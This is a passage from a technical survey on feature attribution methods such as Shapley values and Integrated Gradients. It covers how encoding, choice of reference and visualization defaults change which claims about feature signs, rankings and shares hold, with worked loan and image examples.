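With two bins, the explanations matched 88.6% of the decisions about income. That doesn't guarantee much about the individual scores, because their sum can point to the right decision even when the scores are wrong. Hwang and colleagues also merged racial categories. In a model that predicted who had public health insurance, putting Black and white people in one category reduced the importance of race to nearly zero, while the explanations still matched 98% of the decisions.

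The largest shift Hwang and colleagues report, up to 20 places in the rank of age, comes from separate experiments in which they retrained the model on binned data, so it combines the effects of binning and retraining. The income data also had only eight features, so a shift of 20 places is possible only if the ranking counts each category of a feature separately. The attack on the unchanged model is the more useful result for a reviewer. An auditor who sees only preprocessed data cannot detect this attack, so Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits also cover data preparation.

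### Splitting and merging features

Many models can't use a category such as region directly, so developers use one-hot encoding, which replaces it with one column per region, set to 1 for the applicant's region and 0 for the others. The original category can be recovered for real applicants, but the attribution method divides the output among more features. In Patel's data, 12 features became 106 columns, and occupation would have received 15 scores.

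People often respond by adding up the columns' scores. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it a misconception that this sum equals the Shapley value of the original feature. Suppose a model adds 6 points only if an applicant has a steady income and lives in region A, and the reference applicant has no steady income and lives in region B. Region and income each have a Shapley value of 3. If the model instead receives region as two columns, it adds the 6 points only if column A is 1, column B is 0 and the applicant has a steady income. All three entries must change from their reference values before the output changes, so each scores 2. The region columns add up to 4, so region appears to matter twice as much as income.

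The sum can even depend on applicants who cannot exist. A model that uses only column A and income gives every real applicant the same output as the model above, but column B now scores 0 and the other two entries score 3 each. The difference comes entirely from coalitions that put someone in both regions or in neither. Hwang and colleagues measure the importance of race by adding the scores of its columns, so their figures have this weakness.

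Switching all the columns of one feature together fixes the problem. *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021) proves that treating the columns as a single player gives the original category's Shapley value, which is 3 in the example. If an analyst also needs scores for the separate columns, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* recommends the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players in groups. It first divides the total among the groups, then divides each group's share among its members.

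Integrated Gradients has an advantage over the Shapley value for quantities that add up, such as several loans that make up a total debt. If the model uses only the total, every loan has the same gradient, so the loans' Integrated Gradients scores always add up to the score of the total. Shapley values don't always add up this way. For $F = x_1^2x_2$, with reference $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, each feature has a Shapley value of ½. If $x_1$ is split into two equal loans that enter as separate features, the Shapley value of $x_2$ drops to 5/12 and the loans together get 7/12. As the number of equal loans grows, the Shapley value of $x_2$ approaches 1/3, which is its Integrated Gradients score however many loans there are. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the more general result that Shapley values computed on ever smaller slices of every feature converge to Integrated Gradients.

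Merging features can reverse the sign of an attribution score under either method. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who pays for clicks on search pages and on other websites.

| | Search price per click | Search clicks | Website price per click | Website clicks | Average price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1 | 100 | $0.01 | 100 | $0.505 |
| After | $2 | 100 | $0.02 | 10,000 | $0.0396 |

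Both prices doubled, but the average price fell because most clicks now come from cheap websites. Total spending rose by $299, from $101 to $400. If the features are the average price and the total number of clicks, both methods give price a score of about −$2,397. If each market's price and click count are separate features, the two prices have a combined score of +$150.50. Sun and Sundararajan prefer the second analysis, which computes the scores before adding them up. It is the right one for a claim about how much the two price rises cost the advertiser. The first analysis measures the effect of the average price, which can fall even when neither market's price does.

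## Fixing what the prediction is compared with

A credit model adds 0.1 to its output for every thousand dollars of income, and an applicant earns $40,000. If the reference is someone who earns $50,000, income scores 0.1 × (40 − 50) = −1. If the reference earns $30,000, income scores +1. Both scores are correct. The first measures how much income lowers the applicant's output relative to the richer person's, and the second measures how much it raises the output relative to the poorer person's. Recording income in euros would change neither score, but choosing a different reference person changes which comparison the score describes.

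*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives the example of grading software that awards an essay a B+. A student who asks why probably wants to know what separated the essay from those that got an A−, not from all the essays.

One paper tested two references on a model that predicts whether borrowers on the site Lending Club will default. The model gave one high-income applicant a score of 0.28, high enough for a refusal.

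| Reference | Average output | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts rank first in both comparisons. But "income played no part" is true only in the comparison with all applicants, and Merrick and Taly assumed a lender that refuses 85% of them. Someone asking why they were refused a loan presumably wants to be compared with people who got one.

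### Three ways to treat a feature as absent

The Shapley formula needs an output $v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, so the analyst has to decide what happens to the remaining features, $\bar S$. There are three main options. Here $x_S$ stands for the actual values of the features in $S$.

| Treatment | $v(S)$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single reference $x'$ | $F(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$ | Why this output and not the output for $x'$? |
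| Background distribution $D$ | $\mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\,[F(x_S, R_{\bar S})]$ | Why this output and not the average output for the group $D$? |
| Conditioning | $\mathbb{E}\,[F(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | How does the expected output change as someone learns this person's features one at a time? |

With a background, the absent features take the values of a random member $R$ of the group, regardless of the present features' values. Conditioning averages only over people $X$ who share those values. If the features are statistically independent, conditioning gives the same scores as using the whole population as the background.

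A background score averages over a group of references, so large scores with opposite signs can cancel. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction about whether a well-educated person earned more than $50,000. Education's average score of −0.01 suggests that it hardly mattered, but it scored +0.08 against one subgroup, with 28% of the references, and −0.47 against another, with 2%.

### A score for a feature the model never uses

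Sundararajan and Najmi show how much conditioning can differ from the other two treatments. Their model has two features but uses only the second, returning $F(x) = x_2^2$. The data contain three kinds of input, and $\varepsilon$ is a very small number.

| Share of the data | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ | 1 | 2 | 4 |

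The input to explain is (5, 5). With neither feature known, the expected output is about 2.5, the average of 1 and 4. Only one row has $x_1 = 5$, so learning the first feature raises the expected output to 25. Learning the second feature does the same. Whichever feature is learned first gets the whole increase of 22.5 and the other gets nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 11.25. If the same data is used as a background instead, the first feature scores 0 and the second scores 22.5.

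The score of 11.25 is consistent with the null player axiom, which requires a score of zero only for a feature that never changes $v$. Changing the first feature never changes the model $F$, but under conditioning, adding that feature raises $v$ from 2.5 to 25. Shapley's uniqueness theorem singles out one way of dividing a given $v$ but doesn't determine how to construct $v$ from a model, so all three treatments produce Shapley values.

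Sundararajan and Najmi prove another uniqueness theorem with conditions that apply to $F$ itself. One is that a feature scores zero if $F$ does not depend on it. Another is that if increasing a feature never lowers the output, then increasing it in the explained input never lowers its score. Only the single-reference Shapley value meets all their conditions. Anyone who accepts them has a reason to reject conditioning, but the theorem doesn't determine which reference to use, so it supports the −1 and the +1 in the income example equally.

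### Setting a value or learning it

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the background formula even when features are correlated. They distinguish the facts about a person from the numbers someone enters into the model. In the world, a higher income may lead to higher savings, but at the computer anyone can change the income entry and leave the savings entry alone. To find the effect of the entries in $S$, the analyst sets them and lets the other entries vary as they would have anyway:

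$$\mathbb{E}\,[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\,[F(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

$Y$ is the model's output, and *do* marks values that someone sets rather than observes. The right-hand side is the background formula with the population as the background. The only causal knowledge it requires is that the inputs determine the output. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP scores by conditioning and used the background formula as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the background formula should be the definition instead.

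One argument for conditioning is that the background formula runs the model on impossible combinations of features. Watson (2021), in *Rational Shapley Values*, gives the example of teenage grandmothers, for whom the model's output may be arbitrary because the training data contain nobody like them. Conditioning avoids this, but few people in a dataset share an applicant's exact income. If every value is unique, conditioning on any one feature leaves only the applicant, and all the features get equal scores whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi found that a tiny amount of noise in a diabetes dataset was enough to cause this. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that an analyst who conditions therefore also has to model how the features depend on one another, and errors in that model become errors in the scores.

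The other argument for conditioning is that some people care more about the world than about the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) tested whether conditioning helps in that case, using gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a linear model that gives most genes a weight of zero. Such a model tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group, so it can miss a gene that matters. Ranking the genes by conditional scores found more of the 40 at every position in the list than ranking by background scores.

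For loans, the result was the reverse. Chen and colleagues set each applicant's top-ranked features to their averages, one after another, and the predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when they ranked the features by background score. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model the background score is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average, and setting the feature to its average changes the output by exactly that amount. The experiment confirms that background scores predict the effect of editing entries in this kind of model, but it couldn't have favored conditioning.

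Conditional scores might help an auditor find a proxy for a feature that the developer left out. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, and conditioning still gave that feature nonzero scores because it correlates with features in the model. The same behavior can conceal discrimination. Merrick and Taly describe a model that recommends every man and no woman for a job as a mover, in a population where all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, conditioning gives sex and lifting 0.05 each, although the model ignores lifting. The background formula gives sex 0.10 and lifting 0. A nonzero conditional score therefore supports the claim that a feature carries information about the output, but not that the model uses it.

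*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a fourth treatment, in which setting a feature also changes whatever that feature affects in the world. Watson applied it to a model that imitates COMPAS, a system for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Race scored higher than it did with the background formula, because the score now included the effects Watson assumed race has on other features, such as prior offences. Watson concludes that none of the treatments is generally better and that "each is the right answer to a different question". Some authors call this causal treatment "interventional", while others use the word for the background formula, so a report should give the formula as well as the name.

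### References for images and text

A loan applicant can be compared with another applicant, but there is no obvious reference for an image. Analysts often want a reference that contains no information, but they disagree about what that looks like. The choice matters because, under Integrated Gradients or the single-reference Shapley value, any feature with the same value in the input and the reference scores zero.

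| Reference for Integrated Gradients | Pixels that score zero automatically |
|---|---|
| Black image | black pixels |
| Uniform image of the mean color | pixels of that color |
| Blurred copy of the image | pixels that blurring leaves unchanged |
| Average over many varied images | usually none |

*Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black reference for pictures of skin cancer. Dark color is a strong sign of melanoma, but the darker a pixel is, the closer it is to the reference and the less it can score. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) adds that a black image is usually an outlier for models trained on photographs. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) averages Integrated Gradients over references from the training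 data, so that no single color automatically scores zero.

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) replaces the straight path with one that gradually sharpens a fully blurred image. Full blurring gives every pixel the image's mean value, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes, so this method also compares the prediction with the one for a uniform image. But a pixel that already has the mean value can still get a nonzero score, because its value changes along the path.

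The reference can change the signs of scores as well as their sizes. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, trained classifiers on synthetic data, including simulated brain images. Integrated Gradients gave only positive scores with a reference from inside the data, but a mixture of positive and negative scores with one from outside. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) found a similar dependence on the reference in the Lorenz system, a simplified model of atmospheric convection whose states circle around two lobes. With a reference midway between the lobes, the scores were roughly alike on both. With a reference on the left lobe, the scores were almost zero nearby and grew towards the right lobe.

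For text, an analyst can delete a word, replace it with a neutral one, or put in a special marker that some language models learn to treat as a blank. Each method gives the model a different input. Deleting "not" from "the loan is not safe" leaves a complete sentence with the opposite meaning, while a marker leaves a gap that the model may fill from the context. Reporting only that some words were "masked" therefore doesn't specify the reference.

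Longer texts allow more natural comparisons. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which explains assessments of a firm's risk, uses either an empty text or the firm's data from an earlier period as the reference. The empty text is still a reference, although the paper calls this choice "absolute attribution". Suppose a model rates a report's risk at 0.3, an empty report at 0.5 and last year's report at 0.1. By completeness, the scores add up to −0.2 against the empty report and +0.2 against last year's.

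### When dependence on the reference is a fault

Sarpong and Commey hold that a score's dependence on the reference is a fault only if the report doesn't state the reference or presents the result as the one canonical explanation. The income example supports this, because a score that stayed the same when the reference person's income went from $50,000 to $30,000 couldn't explain the difference between the model's outputs for the two people.

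Morasso and colleagues argue instead that each input has an optimal reference. It should be neutral, which they take to mean that the classifier gives both classes equal probability, and it should be the nearest such point that still resembles the data. This is a reasonable choice for asking what separates an input from an undecided case. But consider a model whose log-odds $F$ are linear, with weights $w_i$. If only distance matters, moving to the nearest neutral point changes each feature in proportion to its weight, and the scores are

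$$\phi_i = F(x)\,\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

All the scores have the same sign, and every applicant gets the same ranking of features by size. You can't tell from a positive score for income whether the applicant's income was high or low, so Morasso and colleagues recommend also reading the average gradient and the change in the feature separately.

The nearest point also depends on the units, so changing them changes the reference person and the scores. With weights of 0.1 per thousand dollars of income and 0.2 per year of job tenure, tenure scores four times as much as income. If the lender records income in tens of thousands of dollars instead, the income weight becomes 1 and income scores 25 times as much as tenure.

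*FRInGe* (2026) reviews methods that average over several references to reduce the dependence on any one of them. The scores become steadier, but they are now relative to a group of references that somebody had to choose, so averaging doesn't produce a canonical explanation either.

Sarpong and Commey's condition is too lenient in one respect, because a report can state its reference and still mislead. The reference may be a value that can't occur. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains models of physical systems, recommends a mean reference over a zero one for quantities such as density, for which zero isn't a valid value. A reference can also be possible but irrelevant. When Merrick and Taly drew every feature of the reference people uniformly from its range, capital gains scored −0.79 for the well-educated person in the earlier example, who had none. Nearly all the invented people had capital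 gains, while over 90% of the real people in the data had none.

A reference that suits one claim can make another impossible to check. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing a rejected applicant with a reference of the same age, so that the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. This makes sense for advice, but in an audit for age discrimination, age would always score zero, however heavily the model relied on it.

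Benchmarks don't establish which reference to use. *OperatorSHAP* found that zero and mean references did about equally well on its tests of faithfulness, but warns that maps from different references may not be correlated. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of treating absent features. A zero reference did best on one common test of faithfulness, although its rankings of features didn't align with those based on real data. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, none of the eight made the reviewers' decisions more accurate.

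### Naming, justifying and testing the reference

A reviewer should ask for a description in words of the reference, whether it is a person, a group, an image or a text, and for the formula used for absent features. The reviewer should then check that the reference fits the decision under review. For advice to a refused applicant, the reference could be approved applicants who match on age and other features the applicant cannot change. For a discrimination audit, the reference must be allowed to differ in the feature at issue.

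The analyst should choose the reference group before seeing the scores. Watson instead proposes computing the scores for several candidate groups and keeping the group whose explanation leads to the highest expected benefit for the person asking. In one example, a defendant is deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS. Watson prefers the reference group that makes racial bias look more likely, since it raises the expected benefit of suing. Fitting the explanation to the decision is sound, but this method selects evidence because it is favorable, so a reviewer can't treat the result as an independent test of bias.

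Even a well-justified question usually allows several references. Many people fit the description "someone the lender would approve," and the question gives no reason to choose one over another. The choice among them is like a convention, so the reviewer can apply the invariance test to it.

Suppose the lender's output is 0.1 per thousand dollars of income plus 0.2 per year in the job, and the lender approves anyone with an output of at least 6. An applicant with $40,000 and three years has an output of 4.6.

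| Approved reference | Income score | Job tenure score |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 and 7 years | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| $55,000 and 5 years | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| $45,000 and 10 years | −0.5 | −1.4 |

Income and job tenure both counted against the applicant for all three references. Income counted more than job tenure for the first two, but not for the third. The average scores, −1.0 for income and −0.87 for job tenure, would support the claim that income counted more and hide the exception.

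If a claim about a score's sign holds for every reference in the set, it also holds for mixtures of these references, because averaging preserves it, so mixtures need no separate test. The same applies to a claim that one score is lower than another, or lower than a fixed multiple of it. Claims about absolute size need a separate test on mixtures, because scores of +3 and −3 average to zero.

If the set includes everyone the lender would approve, few claims will hold for every person in it. A person with a $30,000 income and 15 years in the job also qualifies, and income scores +1 when the comparison is with that person. The reviewer can then narrow the question, for example to approved people with a similar job tenure, or report the share of references for which the claim holds.

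*GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) uses a related test for time series. It keeps the input fixed, changes the background ten times and measures the cosine similarity between the resulting maps, where 1 means that the scores have the same proportions. High similarity suggests that the map as a whole is stable, but it can't establish a particular claim. The explanations (1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0) have a similarity of 0.99 but rank the two features in opposite orders, so the reviewer has to recheck the claim itself with each background.

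## Testing signs, rankings, ratios and thresholds within one explanation

People who use explanations at work mostly look at their signs and rankings. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists when they would say two explanations of one prediction disagree. Of these, 21 named different top features, 19 named different signs, and 18 named a different order among the top features. Hardly anyone compared the scores themselves, and 24 thought scores from different methods were not directly comparable.

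The table summarizes the results so far for a single explanation with exact scores and one reference. The third column covers the Shapley value. The fourth covers Integrated Gradients, because reversibly recoding individual features never changes the Shapley value.

| Statement | New zero or unit for the output | Another increasing output scale | Increasing but nonlinear recoding of an input | Another reference |
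|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero: "postcode scored 0" | Holds | Holds if the feature changes no coalition's output | Holds if the model ignores the feature | Holds if the model ignores the feature |
| Sign: "income raised the output" | Holds | Holds under the dominance condition | Holds if the output only rises, or only falls, with the feature | Can change |
| Signed order: "income raised it more than savings did" | Holds | Holds under the dominance condition | Holds if the model is additive | Can change |
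| Order by magnitude: "income had a bigger effect than debt, up or down" | Holds | Can change, even if the model is additive in log-odds | Holds if the model is additive | Can change |
| Ratio: "twice as much" | Holds | Can change | Holds if the model is additive | Can change |
| Share: "60% of the total" | Holds | Can change | Holds if the model is additive | Can change |
| Fixed threshold: "below 0.1" | Can change with the unit | Can change | Holds if the model is additive | Can change |
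| Top $k$: "the three main features" | Holds | Depends on the order behind the list | Holds if the model is additive | Can change |

"Can change" in the last column means only that the claim has to name its reference. In the other columns, it means that the claim has to name its output scale, unit or encoding and justify that choice.

### Zeros and signs

A feature can have a Shapley value of 0 because the model ignores it, because the input and the reference have the same value for it, or because its effects in different coalitions cancel. In the first two cases, the score is 0 on every output scale, but a cancellation on one scale may not hold on another. Suppose a model with two features has log-odds of 0 when both features have their reference values, 2 when only the first has its actual value, 5 when only the second does, and 3 when both do. The first feature adds 2 on its own and subtracts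 2 when the second is present, so its score, the average of these effects, is 0. In probability, the first feature adds 0.381 on its own and subtracts 0.041 when the second is present, so its score is +0.170.

Integrated Gradients can also produce a zero that depends on the path. In the model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and reference (0, 0), the second feature scores 0 because it is never the smaller number on the way to the input. If the data contain the square root of the second feature instead, that feature's original value is the smaller number for the first third of the path, and its score becomes 1/3. A zero therefore doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. The analyst has to rule out the other reasons for the zero, first by checking whether the feature makes a difference in any coalition.

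A score's sign stays the same under every change of unit, as long as the report names the outcome that the output predicts. The sign describes the whole step from the reference value to the actual value, so it doesn't show which way a small change in the feature would move the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) constructs models that respond in opposite directions near the input even though the feature gets the same score.

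### Rankings with and without signs

A signed ranking runs from the feature that raised the output most to the one that lowered it most. For a model that is additive in log-odds, the ranking stays the same when the output is transformed by any increasing function. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) shows that, for such models, switching features from their reference values to their actual values one at a time in this order, from highest to lowest Shapley value, maximises the sum of the outputs along the way.

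Many reports drop the signs and rank features by magnitude, and this ranking is fragile even for additive models. Suppose the reference applicant has log-odds of 1 and three features of the explained applicant change them as follows:

| Feature | Score in log-odds | Score in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Job tenure | +3.0 | +0.270 |
| Income | +2.1 | +0.192 |
| Debt | −2.0 | −0.210 |

Income's score has a larger magnitude than debt's in log-odds but a smaller one in probability. Debt on its own moves the log-odds from 1 to −1, through the range where probability changes fastest, and lowers the probability from 0.731 to 0.269. Income on its own moves the log-odds from 1 to 3.1, which raises the probability by only 0.226. The signs and the signed order are the same in both columns.

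In probability, whether income or debt has the larger score also depends on job tenure. If job tenure made no difference, income would score +0.354 and debt −0.334, so income's score would again be larger in magnitude. This happens because, as Kumar and Chandran derive for their additive models, a feature's score in probability depends on the values of all the other features, while its score in log-odds doesn't depend on them.

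When one feature has a positive score and another has a negative score, the positive score has the larger magnitude exactly when their sum is positive. A reviewer can therefore test this ranking with the cut-offs used earlier for signed order. As long as both signs hold, the ranking holds on every increasing output scale if the sum is not negative at any approval cut-off and is positive for at least one. Income and debt fail this test because their scores sum to −1/6 with a cut-off at log-odds of 0 (1/6 and −1/3) but to ½ with a cut-off at 4.1 (½ and 0).

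Ranking features in the direction of the total change can avoid the problem. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) ranks absolute values in its experiments but describes this alternative, which reverses all the signs if the scores add up to a negative number and then ranks from highest to lowest. In the example, job tenure comes first, income second and debt last on both scales. But debt looks unimportant at the bottom of the list. Separate lists for features that raised the output and features that lowered it would avoid this. Within each list, the order by magnitude follows from the signed order, so it is just as stable.

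### Ratios and shares

A ratio of attribution scores is meaningful only if the sizes of differences on the output scale are meaningful. In the earlier loan example with income, debt and postcode, postcode scored higher than income on every increasing scale, but by a factor of 2.25 in log-odds and 1.64 in probability. Stretching the step from −1 to 0 far enough brings the factor arbitrarily close to 1. So if the lender knows only the order of the outputs, the strongest claim it can make comparing the two features is that postcode contributed more than income.

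A share is a ratio with a total at the bottom, and it becomes ambiguous when scores have different signs. Analysts have several ways of turning scores of +5, −4 and +1 into percentages:

| Rule | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the total, 2 | 250% | −200% | 50% |
| Divide by the summed magnitudes, 10 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Set negative scores to 0, then divide by the sum | 83% | 0% | 17% |
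| Add 4 to every score, then divide by the sum | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| Apply the softmax function | 98% | 0% | 2% |

The 250% in the first row is correct because the first feature raised the output by two and a half times the net change, and the second offset most of that increase. But such shares grow without limit as the total approaches zero. If the second score were −5.9, the total would be 0.1 and the first feature's share would be 5,000%.

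Dividing by the summed magnitudes keeps every share between 0 and 100% and cancels the unit. Patel uses a signed version for this reason when comparing KernelSHAP scores, which are in units of probability, with LIME's coefficients, which are slopes. However, magnitude shares depend on how the analyst groups the features. Suppose the model is additive and someone merges the first two features into one. The scores are now +1 and +1, so the third feature's share rises from 10% to 50%, although neither its score nor the model has changed. Its share of the signed total stays at 50%.

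The last two rules in the table are harder to defend. Adding 4 to every score gives a share of zero to a feature that substantially lowered the output. The softmax shares depend on the unit of the scores. For example, halving all three scores reduces the first feature's share from 98% to 87%.

The rule for handling negative scores can change a study's findings. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) used attribution scores between words and objects in a picture to predict where people look while listening to a sentence. In the part of the sentence before the object, an effect appeared in all four models when the researchers discarded negative scores, in three when they shifted the scores, in two with softmax, and in none with the raw scores. The researchers infer that negative scores are unreliable or uninformative for this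 task. That may be right, but the larger number of effects is weak evidence for it, and testing the rules on new pictures would be better.

### Thresholds and top-k lists

The claim "any feature scoring below 0.1 is safe to ignore" uses a fixed threshold, so it needs a fixed unit. A log-odds score of 0.08 in natural logarithms is below the threshold, but the same score is 0.115 in base 2, which is above it. Naming the unit solves this, as in "less than one percentage point of probability". A threshold of, say, 5% of the largest score doesn't depend on the unit, but it does depend on ratios between scores, so different features can fall below it in log-odds and in probability.

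Small scores can also add up. In a text of 200 words that each score 0.05, every word is below the threshold, but together they raise the log-odds by 10. Splitting one feature into several columns can likewise leave each column's score below the threshold. The threshold can at most show that each individual score is small.

A list of the top $k$ features needs only an order, so it survives more changes than a threshold does, but the list depends on which order is used. Krishna and colleagues define the top features by magnitude, as most software does, and such a list is as fragile as the magnitude ranking. In the example above, the top two features are job tenure and income in log-odds, but job tenure and debt in probability. A reader who sees only the log-odds list won't learn about debt, which counted against the applicant.

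Top-$k$ lists also hide near ties. Scores of 0.50, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29 produce the same top three as scores of 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.01, although the fourth feature was close to making the list only in the first case. This happens even when the scores are exact, and sampling error makes it worse. Reporting the highest score left off the list would show the difference.

The SHAP library's waterfall plot sorts features by the magnitude of their scores and shows ten rows by default. In an example from SHAP's *waterfall plot* documentation, the last row combines the three features with the smallest magnitudes. Scores of +0.3 and −0.3 in such a row would cancel and leave no visible bar. The example's scores are in log-odds, the default for XGBoost classifiers, so ranking the features by their effect on the probability may give a different order.

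The list of top features can stay the same while the scores change. In Patel's binning experiment, the top three features typically stayed the same, but with three equal-width bins, age's rank under KernelSHAP moved by at least one place for 80% of people. Patel points out that someone using the explanation as a shortlist would have noticed almost nothing, but the numbers would have been different for anyone judging how much age mattered.

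In images, a short list of top pixels can also leave out most of the explanation. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) computed Integrated Gradients for a photograph that a network had labelled "fireboat". The 500 highest pixels held only 7.7% of the total attribution magnitude. Across 63 images of about a million pixels each, it took around 150,000 pixels to reach 80%.

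### What heat-map software does to the scores

A million scores are too many to read, so software displays them as colors. It usually changes the scores first, and after each change they no longer support some of the statements they supported before.

| Step | Example | Statements it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up color channels | +3 for red and −3 for green become 0 | Anything about a single channel |
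| Taking absolute values | −5 becomes 5 | Signs, signed order, shares of the total |
| Dropping negative scores | −5 becomes 0 | Zeros, order by magnitude, shares |
| Clipping high scores at 4 | 10 and 5 both become 4 | Order and ratios among the highest scores |
| Dividing by the image's highest score | 10 becomes 1 | Sizes in units of the output, fixed thresholds |
| Min-max scaling | −5, 0 and 10 become 0, 0.33 and 1 | Zeros, signs, ratios |
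| Smoothing | Neighbouring scores of +6 and −6 become 0 | Anything about a single pixel |
| Coloring | A number becomes a shade | Ratios, unless the reader can recover the numbers |

Some attribution libraries apply several of these steps by default. Meta's Captum adds up the scores across color channels, takes absolute values, clips the highest scores that together make up 2% of the total, rescales each image separately, and draws no color bar. The defaults in TruLens' *Visualization Methods* blur the map, apply a percentile threshold, and show only positive scores.

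Absolute values have already caused one scientific dispute. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and reported that the explanations hardly changed, which suggested that they had little to do with what the network had learned. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, traced the result for Integrated Gradients to the use of absolute values and the inclusion of black pixels. Black pixels make up nearly 80% of a typical image of a handwritten digit and score zero against a black reference, whatever the network does.

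With both choices in place, the rank correlation between the maps of the trained and randomised networks was close to 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4, roughly what they got by multiplying one digit's pixel values by two sets of random numbers. When they kept both the signs and the black pixels, it fell to 0. A comparison of unsigned maps can therefore miss an almost complete change in the scores, though they caution that the drop to 0 doesn't make the explanations trustworthy.

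There is a better case for absolute values when the scores are plain gradients. The sign of a gradient shows whether brightening the pixel would raise the output. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that this sign depends on the scene, since a dark ball on a bright background can produce negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background positive ones. Someone who only wants to know where the network is sensitive can ignore the sign. This argument doesn't apply to scores from a complete method, where a negative sign means that the pixel lowered the output relative to the reference. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) also takes absolute values because its test images mark a signal's location but not its direction, a reasonable choice for a claim about location.

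Dividing every score in an explanation by the same positive number preserves zeros, signs, rankings and ratios, and loses only the unit. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) divides each map by the square root of its average squared score, because zero stands for an estimate of no contribution and should stay where it is.

Min-max scaling moves the zero as well as changing the unit, so it can change the ratios between scores. The benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes absolute values and then rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, so that its metrics depend on where the scores are high and not on "arbitrary scale differences". If the magnitudes in a map are 2, 4 and 10, they become 0, 0.25 and 1, and the largest goes from 2.5 times the middle one to 4 times.

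Rescaling signed scores for display can make positive scores look negative. *Visualizing Results*, a guide to the attribution library Zennit, describes how the default settings stretch the scores from lowest to highest across a color map that runs from blue through white to red. In its example, the scores range from −0.5 to 1, so white falls at 0.25. Pixels with scores between 0 and 0.25 raised the output but appear blue, the color for negative scores, and the guide warns that the map looks "predominantly negative". Zennit's symmetric option fixes this by placing zero at white.

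Scaling each attribution map by its own maximum creates a bright spot even when all the scores are tiny, so a reader can't tell from the colors whether the brightest region changed the output by 5 or by 0.005. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) therefore uses one scale for a set of explanations, based on the 99th percentile of their scores. *CHiQPM* (2025) instead fades the map of an internal feature when that feature is only weakly active.

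Attribution maps are clipped because a few pixels often score far higher than the rest. Smilkov and colleagues found that without clipping, maps can come out almost entirely black. In the fireboat image, the highest score was about 25 times that of the pixel at which the running total reached 75% of the summed magnitudes. On a display with 256 levels of brightness, that pixel would have a level of about 10 and look black. Clipping at the 99th percentile reduced the ratio to 5 and made the pixel visible. It also made the top 1% of pixels look the same, so the map can no longer support a claim about which of them scored highest.

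Smoothing mixes each score with its neighbours, and the result depends on whether this happens before or after taking absolute values. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues observed that positive and negative scores often lie on opposite sides of an edge, so blurring signed scores can erase the edge, while blurring absolute values turns it into a bright band. The neuroimaging study took absolute values before smoothing. For a model that divides the image into patches, *LibraGrad* (2024) interpolates a map with one score per patch to the full size of the image. The smooth outlines come from the interpolation, so they can't support a claim about the exact edge of an object.

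SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues introduced, is a different kind of smoothing. It adds random noise to the image many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and averages the results:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

Here $M$ is the gradient map and each $\varepsilon_k$ is a fresh sample of noise. Smilkov and colleagues introduced the average because gradients can change sharply between images that look identical to a person. The average measures typical sensitivity around the image, rather than at the image itself as the plain gradient does, so the amount of noise determines which neighbourhood it describes. They preferred noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values because the maps looked better, which isn't evidence that this neighbourhood is the right one for a particular claim.

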